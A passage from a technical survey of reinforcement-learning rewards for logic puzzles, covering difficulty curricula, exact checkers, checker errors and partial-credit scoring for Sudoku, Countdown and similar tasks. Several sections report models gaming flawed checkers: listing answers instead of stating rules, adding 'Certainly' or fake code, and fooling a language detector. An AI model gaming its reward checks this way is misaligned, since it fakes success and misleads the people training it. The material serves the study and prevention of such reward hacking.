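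Generators usually make unsolvable puzzles by altering solvable ones. In Minesweeper, the generator changes one number and checks that no arrangement of mines fits any more. In Sudoku, it creates a blank cell whose row, column and box already contain all nine digits between them. These changes don't enlarge the grid, and a solver would reject such a Sudoku cell at once, but models often fail to notice that a puzzle has no solution. Weaker models tend to answer "unsolvable" when stuck, and unsolvable puzzles reward that habit. If these puzzles make up a large share of the training data, answering "unsolvable" could earn more reward than reasoning.

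### Which difficulty teaches a model most?

Liu and colleagues tested this question directly using UltraLogic's calibrated difficulty levels. They drew 10,000 problems from 50 tasks for each of three training sets: easy (levels 1 to 4), medium (4 to 7) and hard (7 to 10). The tasks include constraint-satisfaction puzzles as well as others, such as decoding symbols and following routes through mazes. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on each set for two epochs, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, a binary reward and a small bonus for correct formatting.

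The table gives accuracy in percent after training, averaged over 64 answers to each question. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, BBH and BBEH are collections of varied reasoning tasks, and ARC-AGI is the test of visual patterns. The last row is the average change in percentage points from the untrained model, calculated from the six rows above it.

| Test | 8B, untrained | 8B, easy | 8B, medium | 8B, hard | 14B, untrained | 14B, easy | 14B, medium | 14B, hard |
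|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.2 | 81.7 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 67.6 | 65.1 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| HMMT 2025 | 47.1 | 52.3 | 50.9 | 50.0 | 54.3 | 58.6 | 63.1 | 59.9 |
| BBH | 88.2 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 92.1 | 90.9 |
| BBEH | 29.2 | 31.1 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 33.7 | 36.7 | 34.7 |
| ARC-AGI | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
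| Average change | – | +3.2 | +1.5 | +0.5 | – | +1.9 | +4.8 | +2.9 |

On all six tests, the smaller model gained most from easy data and the larger one from medium data. Hard data barely helped the smaller model, whose training score fluctuated and ended about where it started. The larger model's score on easy data rose early and then levelled off, which suggests it soon ran out of things to learn from those problems.

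Liu and colleagues conclude that models learn best from problems they solve 40% to 60% of the time. A preference for intermediate difficulty agrees with the mathematics of GRPO, but the exact range is less certain. They inferred it from average training scores, after subtracting the formatting bonus, and did not test it by holding the success rate at different values. Their evidence that larger models need harder data comes from only two models, with one result for each combination of model and data.

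According to Koyluoglu's result, the total size of a group's advantages is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct rollouts. This is 0.50 when half are correct, 0.46 at 30% or 70%, and 0.30 at 10%, so a success rate of 35% should be nearly as useful as one of 50%. However, a set of puzzles with an average success rate of 50% gives GRPO no training signal if the model always solves half of the puzzles and never solves the rest, because no group contains both right and wrong answers.

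### Adjusting the difficulty during training

As a model improves, its success rate on a fixed set of puzzles rises, so the rate won't stay at whatever level is best for training. A curriculum changes the difficulty during training, and an adaptive curriculum bases those changes on the model's results.

Li and colleagues' method, AdaC-GRPO, uses 12 groups of picture Sudokus, with four tiers for each board size (4×4, 6×6 and 9×9). Before each round of training, the model attempts a sample of puzzles from each group. It then trains on the group with the highest success rate between 30% and 80%. If no group is in that range, training returns to the previous group, or ends if the model solves more than 80% in every group. The extra testing took less than 10% of the time.

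They compared it with four other methods, all starting from the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B model after it had imitated 300 worked solutions, and with the same number of rollouts. Plain GRPO doesn't adapt the difficulty, and DAPO discards groups of rollouts with identical rewards. CurrReFT follows a fixed schedule from easy to hard whether or not the model is ready. AdaRFT adapts, but Li and colleagues describe it as favouring the puzzles with the most errors. The scores are percentages of test puzzles solved on the first attempt:

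| Method | 4×4 | 6×6 | 9×9 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 19.5 |
| GRPO | 76.2 | 48.1 | 3.9 | 42.7 |
| CurrReFT | 64.9 | 55.5 | 1.2 | 40.5 |
| AdaRFT | 75.0 | 52.3 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
| DAPO | 89.8 | 63.7 | 8.6 | 54.0 |
| AdaC-GRPO | 89.1 | 64.9 | 21.9 | 58.6 |

AdaC-GRPO's advantage over DAPO comes almost entirely from the 9×9 boards, where it solved about 56 of the 256 test puzzles and DAPO solved about 22. It still solved only 1.7% of the hardest tier. Li and colleagues ran GRPO and AdaC-GRPO with three random seeds each. GRPO averaged 41.8% and AdaC-GRPO 58.2%, so the gap between those two is reliable. They ran the other methods only once each.

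The comparison on 9×9 boards makes DAPO look worse than it should because the two methods started from different models. DAPO's figure of 99.7% useless groups came from a model that had only imitated solutions, while AdaC-GRPO's 54.7% came from one that had already trained on smaller boards. The difference shows the value of training on small boards first, but not how DAPO would do after the same preparation.

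Li and colleagues also tried grouping the boards by size alone, and accuracy on 9×9 boards fell to 1.2%. They attribute this to the jump from 6×6 to 9×9 being too large to make in one step. However, the scores for this version match CurrReFT's at all three sizes to within rounding, so they may come from the same run, which would make them weaker evidence about grouping.

The choice of group within the range also mattered. In shorter runs, always training on the group with the highest success rate led to 30.4% on the easiest 9×9 tier, compared with 20.3% for the middle group and 13.0% for a random one. This is hard to reconcile with UltraLogic's 40% to 60%, since the highest success rate in the range is often well above 60%. A possible reason is that a model gains more from a hard puzzle once it has nearly mastered the easier ones, which an average success rate doesn't measure.

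The benefit was much smaller on other problems. When Li and colleagues trained on zebra puzzles, AdaC-GRPO scored 25.0% and plain GRPO 23.5%. On a set of Chinese mathematics problems with pictures, the scores were 48.7% and 47.7%.

Unlike AdaC-GRPO, which chooses among existing puzzles, Zeng and colleagues' RLVE generates new ones as it goes and manages many kinds of task at once. They built 400 generators with matching checkers, including ones for Sudoku, sorting and integration. Each task starts at difficulty level 0, and the program tracks the model's results on each one separately. Once the model has made enough attempts at a task's highest current level, the program adds a harder level if the model's accuracy on those attempts is at least 90%. New problems come from the top four levels, so the easiest ones drop out as the model advances.

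This works only if the levels rise in sensible steps. In sorting, each level makes the list about 10% longer. The Sudoku generator takes much larger steps. Level 0 allows only 4×4 boards, level 1 allows boards up to 9×9, and level 2 allows boards up to 16×16. If Li and colleagues are right about the jump from 6×6 to 9×9, a model could easily get stuck there.

To test the method, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting, and separately on multiplication, with either adaptive difficulty or one of three fixed ranges. With levels 0 to 1, the model eventually mastered every problem, so no group had mixed rewards and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, learning continued, but few problems were at a useful difficulty. Levels 0 to 20 exactly matched the test problems, which gave that range an unfair advantage, but adaptive training still did about as well or better.

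Zeng and colleagues then trained four models on 256 kinds of task together. After 400 steps, the highest difficulty level reached varied from 0 to 12 depending on the task and model. On 50 kinds of task left out of training, all four models did better with adaptive difficulty than with a fixed range of 0 to 20. The fixed range was a fairly weak baseline, though, because many of its problems were far too hard for the models. A fixed range chosen separately for each task would be a stronger one, but Zeng and colleagues argue that nobody could set 256 ranges by hand, and that the right ranges are known only after an adaptive run.

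## How does an exact checker work, and how can it still be wrong?

A checker for Sudoku needs only a few lines of code. It works through these steps in order and gives a reward of 0 as soon as one fails:

1. Extract the answer. The program finds the text between the answer markers and reads it as a grid.
2. Test the shape. A 4×4 puzzle needs four rows of four digits, each from 1 to 4.
3. Compare the grid with the clues. Every digit printed in the puzzle must appear in the same cell of the answer.
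4. Test the rules. Every row, column and box must contain four different digits.

Suppose a model gives the answer on the right to the 4×4 puzzle from the first section:

```
puzzle       answer
1 0 0 4      1 2 3 4
0 4 1 0      3 4 1 2
2 0 0 3      2 1 4 3
0 3 2 0      1 3 2 4
```

The grid has the right shape and keeps all eight clues, and each row contains four different digits. But the first column (1, 3, 2, 1) and the bottom-left box each have two 1s, and the last column (4, 2, 3, 4) and the bottom-right box each have two 4s. These repeats make the binary reward 0, although only two cells are wrong and a partial-credit reward would give the answer some credit.

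The clue test is easy to forget, because the rules of Sudoku mention only rows, columns and boxes. A checker without it would accept this grid as well:

```
1 2 3 4
3 4 1 2
4 3 2 1
2 1 4 3
```

This grid is valid but doesn't solve the puzzle, because the third row should start with 2 and end with 3. A model could memorize it and earn the full reward on every 4×4 puzzle. Once every rollout did so, training would stop, and the model would have learned nothing about solving Sudoku. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) applies the same safeguard to single steps. Its Sudoku checker looks first for changes to existing numbers, then for duplicates.

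An incomplete checker can accept more wrong answers than right ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a zebra-puzzle checker that tests the format and the permitted values but not the full solution. Of the answers it accepted from two Qwen3 models before training, 73.0% and 77.5% were wrong. Its rejections were always right, so the paper's training method makes rejected answers less likely without reinforcing accepted ones. The smaller model's pass@16 rose from 71.3% to 79.4% with this method and to 74.4% with GRPO. These three scores are all multiples of 1/160, so the test may have had only 160 puzzles, in which case the two methods differ by eight puzzles.

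### Testing the rules or matching a stored solution

Many checkers compare the answer with a solution that the generator stored, instead of testing it against the puzzle's rules. If the puzzle has exactly one solution and the stored one is correct, both methods give the same result on every grid they can read. Matching is simpler to program because the same comparison can work for many kinds of puzzle, whereas a rule-testing checker for zebra puzzles needs code for every type of clue.

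When a puzzle has several solutions, matching also affects what the model learns. On the board from the previous section where the 1s and 3s in the top two rows can trade places, a matching checker rejects half the answers of a model that finds each solution half the time. GRPO then makes the rejected solution less likely, although both are correct. This only adds noise if the generator stores one of the solutions at random, but if it always stores the first one its solver finds, the model may learn to imitate the solver's search order.

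*Codoku* (2026), a collection of puzzles in which the solver fills gaps in a program, avoids this problem. The generator starts from a working program, so a solution always exists, but the checker accepts any filling that meets the constraints. The checker also confirms that the visible code is unchanged, just as a Sudoku checker confirms that the clues are unchanged.

Puzzle collections can include puzzles with an accidental second solution. *SymStep* (2026) originally included two logic-grid puzzles that each had two valid solutions, and an automated check found them.

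The prompt can also conflict with the stored solution. *Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) reports a SynLogic generator whose displayed constraints could contradict its stored answer. A matching checker would then reward an answer that breaks the rules the model was given. Running both kinds of checker and examining the cases where their results differ would expose such faults.

### Rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones

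A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that which error a checker tends to make depends on what it tests and who built it. When programs compare mathematics answers with a key, most of their errors are false negatives. In one of those studies, at least 99% of the answers such programs accepted were correct, but the programs rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. Tests for computer code more often produce false positives, because a wrong program can pass a short list of tests.

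A puzzle checker can produce false negatives, rejecting correct solutions because it misreads them. The model may put commas between the digits, or copy out the puzzle before the solution so that the checker reads the wrong grid. The model may also give a valid answer that the programmer didn't foresee, such as a Countdown expression with unusual brackets.

Some failures look like checker errors but have another cause. In the first Countdown run in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a length limit cut off every response. Every rollout failed, so GRPO had no passing responses to compare with the failing ones. The checker was right to reject unfinished answers, but these failures did not show whether the model could do the arithmetic. Once the responses had room to finish, some passed and others failed because their answers were wrong.

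Loose answer extraction causes false positives. If a checker accepts the right answer anywhere in a response, a model can pass every Knights and Knaves puzzle with two islanders by listing all four possibilities. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested a similar fault in an arithmetic checker that took the first number it found as the answer. The checker accepted 83% of the deliberately wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

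A stricter checker, which accepts fewer formats, may reject more correct answers. Ray compared two checkers built on open-source software. The stricter one could not parse 24 of 100 responses, while the other could not parse 10. In this small set, both still accepted all 40 correct answers.

### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

A checker can also run exactly as written and still test the wrong thing. A clear example comes from rule-induction tasks, which are not constraint-satisfaction puzzles but have the same kind of automatic checker. In the tasks from *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025), the model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule on the listed trains and checks whether it sorts them correctly.

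Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models labeled the trains one by one instead of writing a rule. Answers such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" sort the listed trains perfectly but don't explain what makes a train eastbound. Others disguised the list as a rule by naming particular cars, for example by saying that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1. A simple test of the answer's form would catch the plain list but not the disguised one.

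To detect both, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name, leave their properties unchanged, and run the model's original answer again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of old names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming. The table shows the number of shortcuts in 250 tasks at each level of difficulty:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
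|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Olmo 3, 32B and 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shortcuts were most common on hard tasks, and GPT-5 mini took more of them when it reasoned for longer. Helff and colleagues link shortcuts to RLVR because the models in the last row, which they classify as trained without it, never took one. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because both Olmo 3 models were trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts. OpenAI also has not published how it trained its models, so their classification is a presumption. The comparison between Olmo 3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B is stronger evidence, because the newer model had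 the same kind of training for longer.

The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. One copy received its reward from the original checker and the other from a checker that applied the renaming test. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both checkers, on a scale up to 10. For the copy trained with the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. For the copy trained with the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This shows that the original checker can cause the behaviour, at least in one small model with one run per checker.

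A Sudoku checker tests exactly what the task requires, which is a valid grid that keeps the clues. The test can fall short of the task when the answer is something more general, such as a rule or a program, that must work on more cases than the checker tries.

### What checker errors do to training

Even a high rate of random errors need not ruin training. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, purely by chance. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference between them is

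$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6, so correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones and the model can learn, though more slowly. If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how random checker errors affect training on programming problems. They inverted the test results for every rollout in some groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, their Qwen3-8B model scored within one percentage point of a model trained without errors, though the 95% interval for the difference at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance fell substantially at 40%. They chose the errors at random again each time a problem came up, so the results don't apply to a checker that makes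 the same mistake every time.

A model can learn to exploit a mistake that its checker repeats. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* with an arithmetic task from Reasoning Gym. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added different errors to an exact checker. When the checker had no errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

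Repeated false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using it and kept improving. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while Olmo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

Repeated false positives did more damage. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, the models soon earned the full reward almost every time and stopped improving. When it accepted any response that contained "Certainly", progress also stopped early, but the models kept most of their correct arithmetic and added the word. When it accepted any response that contained "python", the models wrote imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

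The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing errors only above the right answer, or only below it. The checker then accepted fewer wrong answers, but the final results were worse, especially for Olmo. This was probably because the reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Repeated false positives don't always do much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 100 per task). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points. The share of rewarded wrong programs did not grow during the 400 training steps.

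The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, whereas a wrong program that passes three tests usually earns one on only a single task. This probably explains why the models learned to exploit the first error and not the second. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their review that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. By that standard, leaving out the clue test in Sudoku is dangerous, because the checker would then accept one memorized grid for every puzzle of that size.

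Wrong answer keys are a different case, because they reward particular wrong answers and reject the right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a mathematics model trained on incorrect keys scored 8.5% to 10.0% lower than one trained on clean data. Gupta and Joshi report an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and 9.8 points when all were wrong.

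Liu and colleagues report much more fragile training in their work on UltraLogic. Training always collapsed if one to three of their 50 task types had a logic error in the solution code or the question template. They don't describe the errors or show the failed runs, so it is hard to tell why their training was so much more sensitive than the others. The training settings may have contributed. In Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a model trained with the same amount of random error ended with a score of 0.68 when the trainer limited the size of each update, and 0.08 when it didn't.

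### Testing a checker before training

Public collections contain enough faults to be worth testing. Sileo and colleagues confirmed serious defects in 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. One Reasoning Gym checker gave full credit to any non-empty answer.

The team had language models look for faults in the source code, prompts, stored answers and checkers. Separately, a model attempted very easy examples, and the team investigated every case in which it didn't get full marks. People reviewed the suspected faults, and the team reproduced each confirmed one by hand. Easy examples expose false negatives well, but they can't expose a checker that accepts everything, because every answer gets full marks. Finding that kind of fault requires reviewing the code or deliberately submitting a wrong answer.

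UltraLogic's test before training has the same limitation. Liu and colleagues ask a strong model to solve samples from the three easiest levels, covering every version of the question text, and keep the task only if the model gets more than 90% right. This should catch a misleading question or a wrong stored answer, but not a false positive or a fault that appears only in harder puzzles.

Ray's method supplies the missing wrong answers with a program that makes deliberately faulty responses, runs them through the checker and a stricter version of it, and lists every response on which the two disagree. For Sudoku, the test set could include a grid with one clue changed, a valid grid from another puzzle, a response with two different grids, and an answer cut off halfway. Checker faults like these are easy to find by trial and error. In all 100 trials with the faulty arithmetic checker, a simple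 search through prepared responses found one that earned an undeserved reward within four tries.

The puzzle generator needs its own test, because a checker that relies on the generator's internal data would miss an error in translating a clue into words. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure, checks its logic-grid puzzles with a separate program that reads the clues from the finished English text and can catch such errors. The study also repeats its main calculation with a second, independently built solver.

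Zhang's audit shows that such tests can predict where a checker will fail in training. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. The tasks with the most such programs were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The audit did not predict how much harm these false positives would do.

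A model's answers change as it trains, so a checker that does well on early answers may do worse on later ones. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the model's own answers at both the start and the end of training.

### A right answer from bad reasoning

A Sudoku checker checks only the final grid, so it also rewards flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In *ContextRL* (2026), which trains models that handle images as well as text, about 8.9% of the training responses had the right answer but flawed reasoning. Another model judged the reasoning, so the figure is an estimate.

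Checking the intermediate boards helps only partly. The checker in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* can report which rule a move breaks and where, but a correctly guessed digit breaks no rule. Checking whether the digit follows from the clues doesn't help either, because in a puzzle with one solution, every correct digit follows from the clues, whether the model deduced it or guessed it.

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task in which a program can also score the reasons a model gives. The model sees a request described by ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and explains why the access rules allow or block it. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so the program can compute every minimal set of features that settles the decision regardless of the other features. An explanation scores well if it cites the features in such a set and few irrelevant ones.

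The first test compared this exact score with a checker that looks only at the decision. When two explanations differed in quality, the decision-only checker preferred the worse one 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half. This is no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually came with the same correct decision.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each kind of reward. Its explanations scored 0.731 at the start. Training on the exact score raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, on access rules the model had not seen. Training on the decision alone left it at 0.714, within the margin of error of the starting score. In 137 of the 150 decision-only steps, every rollout had the same reward, almost always because every decision was right, so the model had nothing to learn from under GRPO-style training.

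Rewarding the explanation also backfired when the score was incomplete. One version checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to cite nearly everything. In one run, this flawed score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and another model, that model also padded its explanations, but their quality fell much less.

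The model stopped learning from the decision-only reward so early partly because allow-or-block decisions were easy for it. On hard Sudokus, it would keep giving a mix of right and wrong answers for longer. The experiment also scored the model's written reasons, which may differ from the process that produced its decision.

Logic grids might allow a similar test. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* computes the smallest number of clues needed to refute a wrong claim about a puzzle. A checker could use the same calculation to test whether the clues a model cites rule out a placement, and whether the model cites more clues than necessary.

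## How is credit given for a partly solved puzzle?

A partial-credit reward can give two wrong answers different scores, but the designer has to decide what to count. A program can count the cells that match the stored solution or the puzzle rules that the answer obeys, and the two methods sometimes give very different scores.

### Scoring one wrong answer

Here is the wrong answer from the previous section again, beside the puzzle and its solution:

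```
puzzle       answer       solution
1 0 0 4      1 2 3 4      1 2 3 4
0 4 1 0      3 4 1 2      3 4 1 2
2 0 0 3      2 1 4 3      2 1 4 3
0 3 2 0      1 3 2 4      4 3 2 1
```

The model has swapped the 1 and the 4 at the ends of the bottom row. The binary reward is 0, the same as for random digits.

A common partial-credit reward for small Sudokus is the share of blanks that the model filled correctly:

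$$r_{\text{blanks}} = \frac{\text{blanks filled correctly}}{\text{all blanks}} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) use this score, and so do Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*. Both train diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) also uses the score and explains that it excludes the clues so that copying the puzzle earns no credit. This shared use is weak evidence that the score is a good one, because the projects are related. Kunde and colleagues took their rewards from an earlier project called d1, and *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* reuses another project's code.

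If the scoring ignores the clues, a model that fills every blank correctly but alters a clue scores 1 with an answer that doesn't solve the puzzle. Checking that the clues are unchanged before scoring prevents this.

A program can also count the rows, columns and boxes that contain four different digits. In the example all four rows pass, along with two columns and two boxes:

$$r_{\text{rules}} = \frac{\text{rows, columns and boxes satisfied}}{\text{all rows, columns and boxes}} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67$$

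This score needs no stored solution, so every valid answer to a puzzle gets the same score. On the board with two solutions from the section on generators, a cell-by-cell comparison would give one of them only 6/10. But the clue test is even more necessary when counting rules, because the memorized grid from the previous section satisfies all 12 rows, columns and boxes without solving the puzzle. *SSL* (2026), which describes a training method with graded rewards, lists four conditions for a correct Sudoku, and none of them mentions the clues.

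The table compares these scores, without a clue test, for four answers to the puzzle above. The last column is the completeness reward, explained below.

| Answer | Binary | Share of blanks | Share of rows, columns and boxes | Share of all cells | Completeness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two digits swapped | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Memorized grid | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
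| Puzzle returned unfilled | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

### The completeness reward

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, designed the completeness reward to guide a model before it can solve many puzzles outright. They used it on four other grid puzzles from Simon Tatham's collection, but the formula works for Sudoku too. After a strict check of the grid's shape, the program finds the cells that match the solution, counts each cell that changed from the starting board twice, and cubes the resulting share:

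$$r_{\text{complete}} = \left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)^{3}$$

Here mᵢ is 1 if cell i matches the solution and 0 if it doesn't, and the weight wᵢ is 2 for a changed cell and 1 for any other. The example has eight clues with weight 1 and eight blanks with weight 2, so the weights total 24. The answer matches all the clues and six of the blanks, for a matched weight of 8 + 12 = 20, so its credit is (20/24)³ ≈ 0.58.

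The extra weight on blank cells reduces the credit for copying. A model that returns the puzzle unfilled matches half of the cells, but only 8/24 of the weight. A larger weight would reduce this share further, and a very large one would make it almost equal to the share of blanks filled correctly.

The power shrinks low scores much more than high ones. Cubing reduces the unfilled board's score from 0.33 to 0.04, but the example's only from 0.83 to 0.58. Cubing also makes each correct cell add more to the reward than the one before. On this board, the first correctly filled blank adds about 0.04 and the last adds 0.23.

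In GRPO, the weight would often have no effect if the score were not also cubed. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. If every rollout keeps the clues, the share of blanks, the share of all cells and the weighted share differ only by such a shift or scaling, so they train the model identically. Cubing changes the relative gaps between the scores, and so changes the advantages.

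The low score for copying matters when some rollouts contain no readable grid. Suppose that, of eight rollouts, four are unreadable and score 0, three copy the puzzle without filling any blanks, and one fills six blanks correctly. If the reward is the share of all cells that are correct, the copies score 0.5 against a group mean of 0.30. Each copy gets an advantage of +0.64, so training makes copying more likely. With the completeness reward, the copies score 0.04 against a mean of 0.09, and their advantage falls to −0.26. The advantage of the one real attempt rises from +1.82 to +2.63.

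Maniparambil and colleagues give double weight to cells that "differ from the initial puzzle board", which could mean cells changed in the solution or in the model's answer. The figures above assume the solution. If the phrase refers to the model's answer, an unfilled board has no changed cells and earns 0.5³ ≈ 0.13. Under this reading, a wrong digit would also lower the reward more than a blank. In the example, leaving the two wrong corners empty would raise the reward from 0.58 to 0.75, if the shape check allowed it.

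The completeness reward is one of three terms:

$$R = r_{\text{exact}} + r_{\text{complete}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{format}}$$

The exact reward is the binary reward, and the format reward runs from 0 to 1. A correct answer in the right format earns 2.1, while the example earns 0.68. An answer with one wrong blank would earn 0.87, so the last correct cell adds more to the total than all the others together. Without the exact reward, leaving one cell unsolved would lower the total much less.

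*SSL* also adds a graded score, multiplied by a constant, to a binary reward. Both correct and wrong rollouts receive the score, so two correct rollouts can earn different rewards.

### Rewards for format

Maniparambil and colleagues include a format reward of at most 0.1, only to keep the responses in a stable format. A response earns a quarter of this reward for each requirement it meets: exactly one closed reasoning section, exactly one closed answer section, reasoning before the answer, and no duplicate opening markers.

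Other projects give format more weight. Stojanovski and colleagues use 0.2 for format and 1.0 for accuracy in some Reasoning Gym experiments. For school mathematics problems, Kunde and colleagues give 0.125 for each correctly placed marker, 0.5 for roughly the right layout, another 0.5 for exactly the right layout, 0.5 for a whole-number answer and 2.0 for a correct answer. With four markers, a wrong whole number in perfect format earns 2.0 out of a possible 4.0.

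A format reward can also keep a model from dropping its reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained a model to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, which is the longest series of rising values that can be picked out in order. When they rewarded only the final number, the model soon stopped writing out its working. Changing the reward to 0.9 for the answer and 0.1 for the format kept the responses longer.

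A small format reward can still have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward for their boards but one has a misplaced marker, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. These advantages are the same whether the penalty for the marker is 0.025 or 0.5. A partial-credit reward makes such ties between boards less likely, because wrong boards then usually earn different scores.

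Format rewards also make training curves harder to interpret. Stojanovski and colleagues saw rewards jump at the start of training, partly because the model was learning the format, so they leave format out of their test scores.

### Answers that are not grids

In Countdown, a wrong total shows little about how close the model came to a working expression. Khandelwal and Gupta's version requires the model to use every given number exactly once. An expression that does this earns 1.0 if it reaches the target and 0.1 if it misses. Anything else earns 0. With 2, 3, 4 and 6 and a target of 24, the expression 6 × 4 × (3 − 2) earns 1.0. Both 6 × 4 + 3 − 2, which makes 25, and 2 + 3 + 4 + 6, which makes 15, earn 0.1. The expression 4 × 6 reaches the target but earns 0 because it leaves out two numbers. Once every rollout uses the right numbers, all failures earn the same 0.1, so the reward no longer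 distinguishes between them.

*PuzzleCraft* (2025), which trains models that handle images, scores a jigsaw by the share of tiles in the right place. The stated aim is to keep a local mistake from making the whole attempt a failure. A picture assembled correctly but shifted one column to the side would still score 0, because every tile would be in the wrong place.

Some answers are sets, such as the list of mines in a Minesweeper puzzle. Counting only the mines found would give full marks to a model that listed every cell. The F1 score prevents this by also counting false alarms:

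$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct items}}{\text{items listed} + \text{items in the solution}}$$

On a board of 25 cells with five mines, a model that lists six cells, four of which are mines, scores 8/11 ≈ 0.73. A model that lists all 25 cells scores 10/30 ≈ 0.33.

When the answer is a sequence, a program can give credit for the part before the first mistake. Alam and Rastogi divide the number of correct entries before the first mistake by the length of the solution, then subtract 0.1 if the answer has the wrong length, with a minimum score of 0. In one of their examples, the rows hold the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, and the longest increasing subsequence is rows 3, 4 and 5. The answer "3, 4" earns 2/3 − 0.1 ≈ 0.57. The answer "2, 4, 5" earns 0, although two of its three entries match the solution. This scoring rule is reasonable if each entry depends on the ones before it, but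 harsh if the model found the later entries independently.

### When matching cells misstates progress

In a constraint-satisfaction puzzle, one wrong value can force many others. Here is a different 4×4 Sudoku:

```
puzzle       answer       solution
3 4 0 0      3 4 2 1      3 4 1 2
1 0 3 4      1 2 3 4      1 2 3 4
0 3 4 0      1 3 4 2      2 3 4 1
4 0 0 3      4 2 1 3      4 1 2 3
```

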